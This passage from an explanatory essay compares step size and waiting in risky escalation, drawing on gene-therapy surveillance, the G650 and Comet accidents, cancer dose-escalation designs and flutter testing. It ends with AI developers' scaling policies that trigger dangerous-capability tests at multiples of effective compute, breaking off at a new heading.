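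However, the slower programme delays the warning from the first cancer, which appears after about five years instead of three and a half because it takes longer to reach the tenth patient. Meanwhile, people excluded by the limit go without a treatment that might help them. The restriction on Skysona reduces this harm by reserving the treatment for boys without a matched donor, who have fewer alternatives.

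### Early markers

A biological marker that changes before the harm appears can shorten the wait. After treatment with Skysona, doctors look for clonal expansion, in which the descendants of one modified cell make up a growing share of the blood. Laboratories can recognise these descendants because they all carry the inserted gene at the same place in their DNA. The prescribing information advises considering extra tests if one insertion site becomes more common, especially if it reaches 10% and lies in a gene known to cause cancer.

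All ten boys had a dominant group of this kind when doctors diagnosed their cancer. In six of them, the insertion was in MECOM, a gene linked to blood cancer. But every boy in the trials, including the 57 with no diagnosed cancer, had some cells with insertions in MECOM, so finding one leaves a boy's estimated risk at 15%. Growth of one group of cells is more informative, but nobody knows which insertions in MECOM or other genes are likely to lead to cancer. Patients treated for a disease related to the immunodeficiency also had insertions near LMO2, but none of their modified cells had begun to multiply abnormally.

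A marker can also be misread. Doctors normally take a rise in liver enzymes in the blood as a sign of liver damage, but in hepatitis B the enzymes may also rise when the immune system clears infected cells. The fialuridine investigators therefore saw a rise as a sign of success and deliberately left it out of their rules for reducing the dose. Even a strict enzyme rule might have failed, because levels in the seven severely ill patients rose on average to less than twice their starting values. Bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, rose more than tenfold, but in several patients it was still normal when they stopped the drug.

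Two healthy volunteers in another fialuridine study had enzyme rises that hepatitis could not explain. Critics later argued that the manufacturer should have stopped all its trials at that point. The Institute of Medicine's committee disagreed, because the volunteers had no symptoms and had taken only 10 mg when the rises began. The rises deserved investigation, but they did not resemble the later poisoning closely enough to predict it.

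Even an accurate marker helps only if doctors can act on it, and they can't remove an added gene from a patient's stem cells the way they can stop a daily pill. For the boys treated with Skysona, early detection mainly allows an earlier transplant. Nine of the ten with cancer had received a transplant by July 2025.

### Surveillance after approval

Once a treatment is on the market, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to regulators. These reports can reveal harms too rare for trials to detect, because far more people use the treatment than took part in the trials. If 3,000 patients receive it, a harm that affects one in 1,000 has a 95% chance of occurring at least once.

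Somebody must still suspect that the treatment caused the harm and report it. The link is easier to suspect when the illness is rare than when patients might have had it anyway, such as liver failure in people with hepatitis. Reports also don't show how many people used the treatment without harm, so regulators need separate records to calculate the rate of harm.

Gene therapies for rare diseases may take many years to reach 3,000 patients. Skysona's manufacturer treated only dozens of people in 2024 across all three of its gene therapies, according to BioSpace's *Genetix’s genetic medicines are officially profitable, with $327M in sales YTD*. The seven cancers that prompted the FDA to restrict Skysona all occurred in boys from the original trials, who had been followed the longest.

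## Waiting in aviation: data review and metal fatigue

Flutter appears within seconds, so a flutter test team pauses between test points mostly so that engineers can calculate the damping and decide whether the next speed is safe. Metal fatigue is a delayed effect. A structure may crack only after thousands of ordinary flights, so no pause between test flights is long enough to reveal it.

### Reviewing data during and between flights

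As in flutter testing, engineers on the ground follow selected measurements by radio (telemetry) during the flight and can stop the test. Between flights, they can study the full recordings, compare them with their calculations and correct the limits for the next flight. If a limit is wrong, engineers watching the live measurements may see no sign of trouble until it is too late.

The US Naval Test Pilot School instructs teams in its manual to stop testing after an unexpected result until someone has analysed and explained it. The US Air Force's flight test centre suspends the affected test points until there is a plan of action. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cites both rules in *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), its report on the loss of a Gulfstream G650 business jet at Roswell, New Mexico, on 2 April 2011.

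Gulfstream also used telemetry in its takeoff tests. Five people followed the tests from a trailer at the airfield. One compared the aircraft's speed at 35 feet with the target, and another marked the data for later analysis. The others relayed wind reports, monitored the data link and observed. The tasks the NTSB lists do not include monitoring how close the wing was to stalling, for which the pilots relied on cockpit warnings.

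### Two rolls before the G650 crash

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The airflow then separates from the wing and lift drops. Close to the ground, this happens at a smaller angle than higher up. Gulfstream had estimated the difference at 2°, based on wind tunnel tests, and had used the same figure for earlier models.

On two test takeoffs, the G650 rolled 8° to the right without a command from the pilot. Each time, the crew lowered the nose and recovered. The table compares the angles Gulfstream predicted with those that later analysis found for these takeoffs and the one that ended in the crash.

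| Takeoff | Predicted stall angle near the ground | Angle at which the wing stalled |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2010 | 12.2° | 11.6° |
| 14 March 2011 | 12.2° | 11.0° |
| 2 April 2011 | 13.1° | 11.2° |

After the November roll, the team decided that the pilot had raised the nose too far and repeated the test immediately. At a briefing later that month, the pilot presented data showing that the angle had peaked at 11.5°. Nobody there considered whether the wing had stalled below the predicted angle.

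In March, the pilots at first blamed the roll on a stall. The lead flight test engineer then looked at the data with one of them and saw that the angle of attack had reached only about 11.5°, whereas he expected no stall below 13°. They concluded that the aircraft had been slipping sideways and that the roll was worse because a system that damps such motion was switched off. They had used the predicted stall angle to rule out a stall, although the roll was evidence that the prediction was wrong.

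They stopped this kind of takeoff test only until the damping system was working again. The tests resumed nineteen days after the second roll, with the stall prediction still uncorrected.

Gulfstream had also made the stall warning, which shakes the pilot's control column, less sensitive. Warnings had been interrupting takeoff tests, so a week before the March roll the company raised the threshold from 85% to 90% of the wing's usable range of angles. The aircraft reached about 86% during the roll, so the old setting would probably have triggered a warning. Ten days after the roll, the lead engineer reduced the estimate of the ground effect from 2° to 1.6°, apparently because he had misinterpreted flight data.

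The NTSB found that data from the two rolls were enough to work out the real effect, which was as much as 3.5°. For the takeoff on 2 April, the stall angle away from the ground was 14.7°. Subtracting 3.5° gives 11.2°, the angle at which the wing stalled.

### The crash and the NTSB's findings

On 2 April, the team was also trying to meet a speed target. To keep its promise that the G650 could use a 6,000-foot runway, Gulfstream needed the aircraft to be flying no faster than the target speed at 35 feet. All 11 completed takeoffs that day exceeded the target by 4 to 12 knots, so the crew raised the nose further and sooner.

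On the twelfth takeoff, with one engine at idle to simulate a failure, the right wing stalled just after liftoff. The stall warning, set at 12.3°, came 1.7 seconds later. Even the old setting, equivalent to 11.6°, would have been too high to warn the crew before the stall. The right wingtip struck the runway, and the aircraft slid into a concrete structure and burned, killing all four people on board.

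The target speed was too low, and Gulfstream later raised it from 135 to 150 knots for the same conditions. According to the NTSB, the company could have tested safely without knowing the exact stall angle if it had calculated the speeds correctly. Results from the November tests could have exposed the error, but the lead engineer, who had many other duties, finished his draft report only about a week before the crash. The group that set the speeds reviewed the draft a month after the crash.

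The NTSB concluded that Gulfstream's aggressive schedule, together with weak technical oversight and safety management, had made staff reluctant to challenge assumptions or point out odd aircraft behaviour that could slow the programme. It listed the inadequate investigation of the two rolls among the probable causes. Its chairman, Deborah Hersman, said that "two prior close calls should have prompted a yellow flag," according to AVweb's *NTSB*.

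A longer minimum wait between flights would probably not have prevented the crash, because more than four months had already passed since the first roll. Gulfstream had no rule that made further flights depend on a senior engineering review of any unexpected result. It had analysed similar rolls in tests of two earlier models, but in one case the wingtip had struck the runway and in the other the aircraft had landed hard. The G650 rolls before the crash did no damage and received less attention.

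Gulfstream suspended these tests until the end of 2011. When they resumed, engineers at the test site compared the aircraft's behaviour with computer simulations in real time. If the two differed and nobody could immediately explain and correct the problem, testing would stop. The G650 received its certificate in September 2012, about a year later than planned.

### The Comet and metal fatigue

Metal fatigue is cracking under repeated loads, each too small to break the structure by itself. The latency depends mainly on the number and size of the loads, so engineers often measure it in flights instead of years.

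The de Havilland Comet entered service in May 1952 as the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, and the pressure difference across its cabin wall was about 50% greater than usual. The cabin stretched as the aircraft climbed and relaxed as it descended, so each flight was one pressure cycle.

*Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955) gives the findings of the British court of inquiry into the loss of two Comets. De Havilland had tested sections of the cabin at twice the working pressure. Its engineers and outside experts believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue in service. By mid-1952, specialists had begun to doubt this, and in July 1953 de Havilland started a fatigue test on the front section of a cabin. The section withstood 18,000 cycles before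 it cracked at the corner of a window. By then, no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights, and de Havilland expected each to make about 10,000 in its lifetime.

On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline suspended its Comet services while a committee looked for possible causes. The committee considered fire the most likely. De Havilland's engineers did not suspect the cabin, because they thought the 18,000 cycles had shown it was strong enough.

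Flights resumed on 23 March after many modifications, although the cause of the first crash was still unknown. Sixteen days later, another Comet crashed near Naples. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government laboratory examining the wreckage, did not receive the front of the first aircraft's cabin until a week after the second crash.

The laboratory then tested a complete Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. Engineers built a tank around the cabin and filled both with water. To simulate a flight, they pumped extra water into the cabin and then released it, while other equipment bent the wings as gusts would. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. After the equivalent of another 1,830 flights, the cabin split, starting at the corner of a window.

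| Structure | Pressure cycles at failure or loss |
|---|---|
| Comet lost near Naples | 900 |
| Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Complete Comet in the water tank | 3,060 |
| De Havilland's test section | 18,000 |

The court concluded that fatigue had burst the cabin of the Elba aircraft. Investigators had found signs of fatigue beside a window in the wreckage and had ruled out the other causes they considered. The chief technical officer of Britain's Air Registration Board was less certain. He thought it improbable that two cabins would fail after about 1,000 flights if the average cabin lasted 3,000, though he could suggest no other cause. The transport minister told Parliament that the court could not positively establish the cause of the Naples crash because no wreckage was recovered (Hansard, 1955).

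Structures built to the same design can have very different fatigue lives. The court said that in highly stressed structures, the longest life may be at least nine times the shortest. The water-tank cabin lasted 3.4 times as long as the Naples aircraft, so the two losses were compatible with the test. If the 18,000-cycle section had been the strongest in a ninefold range, the weakest cabin would have failed after 2,000 flights, one-fifth of the planned life.

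The section lasted 20 times as long as the Naples aircraft, so it was probably also unrepresentative of a complete cabin. The court's technical advisers noted that a stiff bulkhead closed the section's open end, near the windows of interest, and could have changed the stresses there. The earlier high-pressure tests may also have made the section last longer. Stretching metal beyond its elastic limit can leave it compressed when the load comes off, which slows cracking.

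### Half the test cycles

US regulation 14 CFR 25.571, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25.571*, now requires manufacturers to show, with evidence from full-scale fatigue testing, that widespread fatigue damage will not occur within a stated number of flights or hours. The FAA may certify an aircraft before the test is complete if the agency has approved a plan for finishing the test. Until the test is complete, no aircraft may exceed half the number of cycles accumulated on the test structure, which engineers load repeatedly on the ground.

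Suppose an airliner has a planned life of 40,000 flights, and the busiest aircraft makes 2,000 a year. The test article has completed 10,000 cycles when passenger service begins and adds 20,000 a year.

| Years in service | Cycles on the test article | Most flights allowed | Flights by the busiest aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 4,000 |
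| 3 | 70,000 | 35,000 | 6,000 |

A durability test normally covers two lifetimes, according to AFGROW's *Damage Tolerance Test Articles*, part of a design handbook. This test would reach 80,000 cycles after three and a half years, when the busiest aircraft had made 7,000 flights, so the airline would never have had to wait for it.

More generally, if the test article starts with T cycles and adds R a year, while the busiest aircraft makes r flights a year, the aircraft stays within the limit for as long as

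r × t ≤ (T + R × t)/2,

where t is the number of years in service. If R is at least 2r, the aircraft never reaches the limit. If the test is slower, the aircraft reaches it after T/(2r − R) years. In the example, if the test equipment broke down on the first day of service and nobody repaired it, R would be zero and the busiest aircraft would have to stop flying after two and a half years. A rule based on a fixed date would let it continue even though the test had produced no new evidence.

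A test can run this fast because engineers can leave out the hours of cruising between changes in load. In the Comet tank, a three-hour flight took five minutes, according to a newsreel script on the Learning on Screen website. At that rate, the 1,830 simulated flights would have taken just over six days of continuous running, compared with two and a half years for an aircraft making two flights a day. Doctors following gene therapy patients can't speed up the wait this way.

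The speed of the test matters more than the factor of two. Half of 3,060 is 1,530, and both Comets were lost before they had made that many flights, so the limit alone would not have saved them. At five minutes a cycle, though, 3,060 cycles take 255 hours, or about a month at eight hours a day. If de Havilland had begun such a test on a complete new Comet when passenger service started, and the aircraft had failed at the same point, the company would have known of the danger more than a year before either crash.

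When a crack appears in the test article, the test's lead over the fleet gives engineers time to respond. If the test article in the example cracked at 30,000 cycles, one year after the fleet entered service, the busiest aircraft would have made only 2,000 flights. With testing halted, that aircraft would take another six and a half years to reach the limit of 15,000. But if fatigue lives varied ninefold, as in the Comet, the weakest aircraft might crack after about 3,300 flights, which the busiest would reach in another eight months. Engineers would therefore need to inspect or repair the fleet long before the legal limit.

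Around the time of the Elba crash, a ground test gave warning of fatigue in the Comet's wing when cracks appeared in a prototype wing after the equivalent of about 6,700 flying hours. The Elba aircraft had flown 3,681 hours. The committee called for a modification and two special inspections before flights resumed.

The test still has to include the loads that cause the damage. The Comet tank test did not reproduce engine vibration, buffeting by the jet exhaust or the loads of takeoff and landing. One of the investigators therefore estimated that 3,060 cycles in the tank might correspond to about 2,500 flights in service. Corrosion can also weaken a structure, but it develops slowly, so a test that compresses years of flights into months may miss it.

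## What small steps cost

Unlike a fatigue test, a drug trial has to run in real time, so every extra dose level adds another full wait. To raise a dose by a factor R with a step ratio r, a trial needs

n = ln R / ln r

steps, rounded up to a whole number. Each step takes one observation window plus one review. With a 28-day window and a week for the review, that is 35 days. The table shows a hundredfold climb in which three people receive each dose.

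| Step size | Steps | Days to reach the top level | People treated on the way up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 7 | 245 | 21 |
| Add 40% | 14 | 490 | 42 |
| Add one-third | 17 | 595 | 51 |
| Add 15% | 33 | 1,155 | 99 |

Raising the dose by a third each time, instead of doubling it, adds 350 days and 30 people to the trial. Small steps also increase the time added by a cautious starting dose. If the trial starts ten times lower, a team that doubles the dose needs three more steps, or 105 days, while a team that adds a third needs eight more, or 280 days.

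Designs such as TITE-CRM save time by shortening the wait at each step, but the number of steps still depends on the step ratio.

### Patients who receive too little

Most of the extra people receive low doses. Healthy volunteers lose nothing by this, but patients with cancer usually join a phase 1 trial hoping the drug will work. Simon, Freidlin and colleagues (1997), in *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology*, point out that most of these patients would not benefit even at the MTD, but that a much lower dose probably reduces whatever chance they have.

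Some patients in dose-escalation trials were taking drugs that turned out to work. In their 2009 review, Le Tourneau and colleagues list the first human trials of 25 cancer drugs that US regulators later approved. Twenty-one of the trials used the 3+3 rule, and more than half of those tested six or more dose levels. The paclitaxel trial spread 34 patients over 11 levels, and the imatinib trial 83 over 14.

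Patients on a low dose may lose less benefit with a targeted drug than with chemotherapy. *Recruitment, outcomes, and toxicity trends in phase I oncology trials* cites a study of almost 700 phase 1 patients at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, most of them on targeted drugs. Patients who received less than a quarter of the maximum tolerated dose did about as well as those who received more than three-quarters of it.

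That result weakens the complaint about undertreatment, but it doesn't show that dose is irrelevant. If most of the drugs failed at every dose, the pooled results would look similar across doses even if a few drugs worked only near the MTD. The complaint also remains strong for chemotherapy, which made up most of the field for years. Ferte, Soria and Penel (2011), in *Dose-Levels and First Signs of Efficacy in Contemporary Oncology*, reviewed 317 phase 1 cancer trials published between 1997 and early 2009. Of these, 201 tested conventional cell-killing drugs alone and 74 tested targeted drugs alone.

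### Accelerated titration

Simon and colleagues designed accelerated titration to get through the low doses quickly. One patient receives each dose, and the dose roughly doubles from one patient to the next. This phase ends when one patient has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) or two patients have moderate side effects. Two more patients then join at the current dose, and the trial continues with ordinary cohorts of three to six patients and dose increases of 40%.

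Patients already in the trial can move up too. If a patient has had no more than mild side effects in one course of treatment, the next course uses a higher dose.

In an example that Simon and colleagues generated by computer, the sixth patient started at 29 times the first patient's dose. A standard trial with 40% steps would have treated 30 patients before anyone received that dose.

To compare designs, they needed a model of how patients respond. They scored the worst side effect in each course as

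y = log(d + aD) + b + e,

where d is the dose in the present course and D is the total from earlier courses. The number a measures how far toxicity builds up, b is the patient's own sensitivity, and e is random variation from one course to the next. As y rises, it passes thresholds for moderate, dose-limiting and unacceptable toxicity. Simon and colleagues fitted the model to 20 real trials of nine drugs, then simulated each trial 1,000 times under each design. The table gives the average number of patients per trial, grouped by their worst side effect over three courses.

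| Design | All patients | Mild or none | Dose-limiting | Unacceptable | Share with either severe grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cohorts, 40% steps | 39.9 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 18% |
| One patient at first, 40% steps | 24.4 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 38% |
| One patient at first, doubling until toxicity in a first course | 20.7 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 53% |
| One patient at first, doubling until toxicity in any course | 21.2 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 45% |

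Simon and colleagues count patients with mild or no side effects as undertreated. Compared with the standard design, the design in the last row had about 18 fewer undertreated patients and about two more patients with severe toxicity. It identified the MTD about as accurately.

For someone deciding whether to enrol, the share of patients who have severe toxicity matters more than the total number. The accelerated trial raises a patient's risk of severe toxicity from 18% to 45%, because fewer people take the safe low doses. In return, the patient is much more likely to receive a dose that could work. The trade-off is worse for a targeted drug that works at a dose with few side effects, since a patient without side effects may already be receiving an effective dose.

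A team can keep most of the benefit without raising the dose for patients already in the trial. In simulations of the last design without these increases, 7.0 patients had mild or no side effects, up from 4.8, and 8.2 had severe toxicity, down from 9.4. The severe toxicity figure was less than one patient higher than in the standard design.

Raising a patient's own dose also makes the results harder to interpret. If a patient takes 10 mg, then 20 mg, then 40 mg, and falls ill in the third course, the cause may be the 40 mg dose or the 70 mg total. The model can separate the two by estimating the parameter a, but Le Tourneau and colleagues found that teams often choose the MTD by the ordinary 3+3 rule and never fit the model.

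The effect on trial length depends on how easily patients can be recruited. If they are scarce, treating one per level instead of three saves time, but if they are plentiful, a cohort of three takes little longer than a single patient, and only the number of dose levels matters. Simon and colleagues therefore counted cohorts as well as patients. Doubling the dose reduced the number of cohorts substantially. Treating single patients with 40% steps slightly increased it, because the trial sometimes overshot and had to test lower doses again.

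### Steep curves

Individual drugs differ widely from these averages. In a model fitted to one trial of chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, the estimated dose with a 50% chance of unacceptable toxicity is about 12 times the dose with a 50% chance of moderate toxicity. A team that doubled the dose at each step would have several chances to see moderate side effects and slow down.

In one trial of 9-aminocamptothecin, the dose that usually caused unacceptable side effects was only about 1.34 times the dose that usually caused mild ones. A 40% increase could therefore take patients from the lower dose past the higher one, as could a doubling. Slowing the escalation after the first side effects appeared would help little if those side effects were already unacceptable.

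In three trials with very steep curves, including this one, acceleration added more than three patients with unacceptable toxicity. In 12 of the 20 trials, it added one or none. Both counts leave out the riskier of the two doubling designs. The average of about one extra patient is therefore a poor guide to any particular drug, and the team can't measure how steep the curve is until it gets near the dangerous doses.

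### What real trials gained

Dancey, Freidlin and Rubinstein (2006), in *Accelerated titration designs*, reviewed 36 published trials that used the method, with 911 patients in total. The median trial tested six dose levels over a 16-fold range. In four trials, the accelerated phase exceeded the dose the investigators finally recommended.

Thirteen patients, or 1.4%, died from side effects. Dancey and colleagues cite a death rate of about 0.5% for phase 1 cancer trials in general, which would have been about five deaths here. They stress that only one of the 13 deaths occurred during the accelerated phase, but accept that fast early steps may have led some trials to overshoot by more, or in more patients, later on.

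The gap is too large for chance alone to explain, but it doesn't prove that acceleration caused the extra deaths, because trials in general may include more drugs that doctors already know how to dose. On the other hand, investigators mostly chose accelerated titration for drugs from familiar chemical classes, or for biological drugs with little risk of severe, irreversible harm, so its record with less familiar drugs could be worse.

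A later review, *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012), compares accelerated trials with standard ones. It covers 84 first-in-human trials that tested targeted drugs and reached an MTD. All but two used one of the designs in the table.

| Design | Trials | Median number of dose levels | Mean ratio of MTD to starting dose | Mean number of patients above the MTD |
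|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 41 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Accelerated titration | 35 | 8 | 22 | 10 |
| Modified CRM | 6 | 10 | 30 | 4 |

Accelerated trials escalated more than twice as far as 3+3 trials on average, but the mean number of patients treated below the MTD was similar for all three designs, between 19 and 23. The simulations had predicted a large reduction in this number because they compared the designs from the same starting dose.

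Dancey and colleagues had noticed one likely reason. Investigators who planned to accelerate often chose a much lower starting dose than they would have used in a standard trial, so the longer climb used up what they saved by accelerating. Le Tourneau and colleagues suggest another, that teams choose aggressive designs for drugs whose animal tests show a wide gap between useful and toxic doses. Either way, the trials differed from the start, so the comparison can't show how a given drug would have fared under another design.

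The CRM's low count of patients treated above the MTD comes from only six trials. The review also doesn't show which design was fastest, because only 20 of the 84 trials reported how long they took.

### The price of a month

In *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development*, Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2025) put the direct cost of running a phase 1 trial at $7,829 a day. They work at the non-profit Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development and averaged the budgets of real trials across all kinds of disease. At that rate, a month costs about $235,000, and the extra 350 days that one-third steps take compared with doubling cost about $2.7 million.

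Delayed sales cost far more. Smith and colleagues divided the total sales of each of 645 drugs launched since 2000 by its days on the market and got about $800,000 a day, although the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials reports the study's figure as about $500,000. At those rates, a month of delay costs $15 million to $24 million in sales, and 350 days cost $175 million to $280 million. The industry has long quoted $4 million to $5 million a day, a figure based on the best-selling drugs of the early 1990s.

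Even the lower estimate overstates what a delay costs at the start of testing, because it counts only drugs that reached the market. If one in ten drugs that start testing reached the market, the expected loss from 350 days would be $17.5 million to $28 million. That is still six to ten times the direct cost, so a company has a strong financial reason to take large steps even when the trial is cheap to run. Lost sales measure the company's loss but not the patient's, which may be much more than the price of the drug, or almost nothing if a similar drug is already on sale.

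### Saving flight time

In flight testing, small steps require more test points and flights. The number of points is the number of speeds multiplied by the number of altitudes and the number of loads the aircraft can carry, so a smaller gap between speeds adds points at every altitude and with every load. Even a small change to an aircraft can mean repeating the tests. Brenner, Lind and Voracek (1997), in *Overview of Recent Flight Flutter Testing Research at NASA Dryden*, describe an F/A-18 fighter that needed a new flutter clearance after engineers altered its left wing, adding about 35 pounds.

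The team then used the same aircraft to study ways of shaking it in flight, and flew 260 test points. Most sweeps through the range of frequencies lasted 15 to 60 seconds. At 30 seconds each, 260 sweeps would take just over two hours. Earlier in the programme, the team had flown 80 manoeuvres in six flights, or about 13 a flight. At that pace, 260 points would take about 20 flights. The measurements take up little of the total time, because the aircraft also has to take off, climb, settle at each speed and return.

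If a fighter is tested at 11 speeds and three altitudes with six combinations of weapons and fuel tanks, the programme has 198 test points. Adding a speed halfway between each pair of adjacent speeds raises the total to 378. At 13 points a flight, the programme grows from 16 flights to 30.

The extra flights add risk. At each additional test point near its flutter speed, an aircraft could meet a gust or exceed the planned speed in a dive. Beyond some number of points, smaller steps make the programme more dangerous as well as longer.

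Engineers can save time by shortening each measurement. Brenner and colleagues found no significant advantage in a 60-second frequency sweep over a 30-second one. Fitting several short sweeps into the same 30 seconds strengthened the response of one wing vibration and left most of the others unchanged. But rising and falling sweeps at the same speed produced quite different responses. A team that makes only one measurement can't tell whether a difference like this comes from the method or from a change in the aircraft.

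Harris (2004), in *Expanding a Flutter Envelope Using Data From Accelerating Flight*, proposed that the pilot accelerate steadily through the speed range, without pausing at test points, while engineers analyse short stretches of the recording. *Expanding a flutter envelope using accelerated flight data* (2000) had already reported, from calculations and simulations of an F-16, that typical accelerations have little effect on the vibration. Harris agreed, and found that engineers could extract accurate frequencies and damping from stretches short enough that the speed changed little. He also showed that, at least in principle, they could predict the vibration at higher speeds and end the run before the aircraft became unstable.

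Accelerating without stopping could save a lot of time. An aircraft that gains 2 knots a second goes from 250 to 450 knots in 100 seconds. Stopping every 25 knots for 90 seconds of measurement takes 13.5 minutes, plus the time to settle at each speed.

The team gives up the pause to analyze data before going faster. If each damping estimate needs five seconds of data, the aircraft gains 10 knots while the team collects it. If damping fell gradually over 50 knots, the decline would last 25 seconds, long enough for several estimates. On the steepest curves that the FAA describes, damping could reach zero 10 to 20 knots after it begins to fall, which is 5 to 10 seconds at this acceleration. The engineers would have one or two estimates, and the pilot would still be accelerating while they worked out the second.

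The flutterometer is meant to improve prediction so that a team can skip test points instead of rushing through them. But the team then has to trust a computer model at speeds where it has taken no measurements. If the model predicts flutter at too low a speed, the aircraft is limited to a smaller flight envelope than it could safely have had.

### When each choice wins

A reliable prediction removes most of the conflict between speed and caution. Suppose a drug's MTD is 100 times the starting dose. A team with a good estimate of the MTD can double the dose five times, to 32 times the start, and then raise it by one-third four times. This takes nine steps and 315 days, only 70 days more than doubling throughout. If the team trusts its estimate less and switches to one-third increases after three doublings, escalation takes 12 steps and 420 days.

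A wrong prediction can also lead to doses that are too high. If the true MTD is 20 times the starting dose, the fifth doubling takes patients from 16 to 32 times the starting dose, 60% above the MTD. On the moderately steep curve used earlier for dose steps (b = 3), 64% of them would have a DLT. Accelerated titration partly protects against this, because moderate side effects at a lower dose can end the doubling early.

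Pharmacologists have tried to improve the prediction by measuring blood levels. Collins and colleagues proposed measuring the drug exposure that kills 10% of mice and using it as a target for human exposure. The dose can then rise quickly while human exposure is far below the target. The method needs a sensitive blood test with fast results, and it fails if people and mice react differently to the same exposure. Only one of the 84 trials in the 2012 review used it.

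Small steps prevent few DLTs where the curve is shallow. With b = 1.5, doubling the dose from the MTD causes, on average, less than half a DLT more in a cohort of three than raising it by a third. Over a hundredfold escalation, the smaller steps take 350 more days and require 30 more patients. On a steep curve, the severity of DLTs matters more than their number, because the same step can turn a treatable reaction into a fatal one.

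Dancey and colleagues accept large steps and one patient per dose when doctors know the class of drug well, expect patients to process it similarly, and can monitor and treat its side effects. They prefer small steps when the likely harm is severe and irreversible, especially if the dose-toxicity curve is also steep. Wide differences between patients call for more people at each dose rather than smaller steps, because one patient's good result is weak evidence of how the next will respond.

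Irreversibility also helps to explain why flight testers take much smaller steps than doctors. A low white-cell count usually recovers, whereas flutter can destroy the aircraft and kill the crew. Extra steps also take much less time in flight testing. Ten more test points like those on NASA's test wing need 15 minutes of measurement and perhaps one more flight, while ten more dose levels take almost a year. It makes sense to take smaller steps where they add little time and the harm is permanent.

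The case for speed is strongest when people are dying for lack of a treatment. If a drug has a 5% chance of working and would then prevent 1,000 deaths a year, a 350-day delay leads to about 48 additional deaths on average. For a new headache pill with good alternatives, the same delay does patients very little harm. The calculation assumes that a day lost in phase 1 delays approval by a day, which may not be true if the company can use the time to prepare later trials.

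*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an opinion article, argues forcefully against delay. It cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded in 1973 that US rules requiring proof that a drug works had slowed new drugs without measurably improving safety. It also cites an analysis which found that, for pancreatic cancer, regulators should accept a 24% to 28% chance of approving an ineffective drug, instead of the usual 2.5%. Both examples concern the standard of proof for approval. They show that delay can kill, but they don't support any particular dose step, since too large a step can injure the patients whom speed is supposed to help.

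Dancey and colleagues cite an editorial that took the 0.5% death rate in phase 1 cancer trials, among patients whose disease was often rapidly fatal, as a sign of too much caution. For such patients, a better chance of an active dose may well justify a somewhat higher risk. But the death rate may be low because of the caution, and the 1.4% rate in the accelerated trials is a reason not to assume that it would stay the same with larger steps.

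The argument for faster escalation is weaker for healthy volunteers, who would bear the added risk while other people benefited. Moving faster can also cause delays, as when the G650 crash halted Gulfstream's takeoff tests for months.

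## Step size in the development and release of AI models

AI developers weigh speed against caution when they train a more capable model and again when they give more people access to one. Capability has no agreed unit, as a dose has milligrams and a speed has knots, so developers began by measuring what goes into a model.

### Tests at multiples of effective compute

Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computation used to train a model and the efficiency of the training methods. Researchers keep finding better methods, which produce a more capable model from the same computation. If a company uses three times as much computation as before, with methods that are three times as efficient, its effective compute grows ninefold. This example comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the maker of the Claude models will manage catastrophic risks.

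Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies planned to repeat their tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, whenever effective compute had grown by a set multiple.

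| Developer and date | Growth in effective compute that called for new tests | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | Every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | Every three months of progress in fine-tuning |

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model after its main training run. OpenAI also promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, and asked its testing team for a monthly report.

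These multiples told a developer when to test. They did not limit the size of the next model. Suppose a new model will use eight times the effective compute of the last one, in a training run of 16 weeks. The new model draws level with the old one after two weeks and reaches twice its effective compute after four weeks, four times after eight and eight times at the end. A twofold rule calls for tests in weeks 4, 8 and 16, a fourfold rule only in week 8, and a sixfold rule only in week 12. (This treats a half-trained model as equal to a finished one that used half the compute, which is only roughly true.)

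Anthropic's first policy also included a safety buffer. The company aimed to design tests that would give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger. With a test at every fourfold increase, at least one test should fall between the warning level and the dangerous one. The same rule applied to the hypothetical fever drug, whose warning zone spanned a ratio of 1.5. Anthropic had to estimate the width of its zone too, and the buffer works only if the estimate is right.

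When tests are required each time growth reaches a fixed multiple, faster progress makes them more frequent. In Anthropic's example, a year of progress at a normal rate produces ninefold growth. At double that rate, the year's growth would be 81-fold. Both figures are illustrations of how the rules work, not measurements.

| Rule | Months between tests at 9-fold growth a year | Months between tests at 81-fold growth a year |
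|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 times | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 6 times | 9.8 | 4.9 |

A test every three months would allow growth of 1.7 times at the slower rate and 3 times at the faster one. A calendar rule therefore permits larger steps as progress speeds up, while a compute rule keeps the step the same but leaves less time for testing. Anthropic originally used both rules, which guarded against both problems. In October 2024 the company kept the fourfold compute trigger but lengthened the calendar trigger to six months, which would allow ninefold growth at the faster rate.

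Short delays matter much less. According to AI Productivity, Anthropic disclosed that it finished some evaluations three days late in the policy's first year. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute rises by about 2% in three days.

### Why equal steps in compute can be unequal in danger

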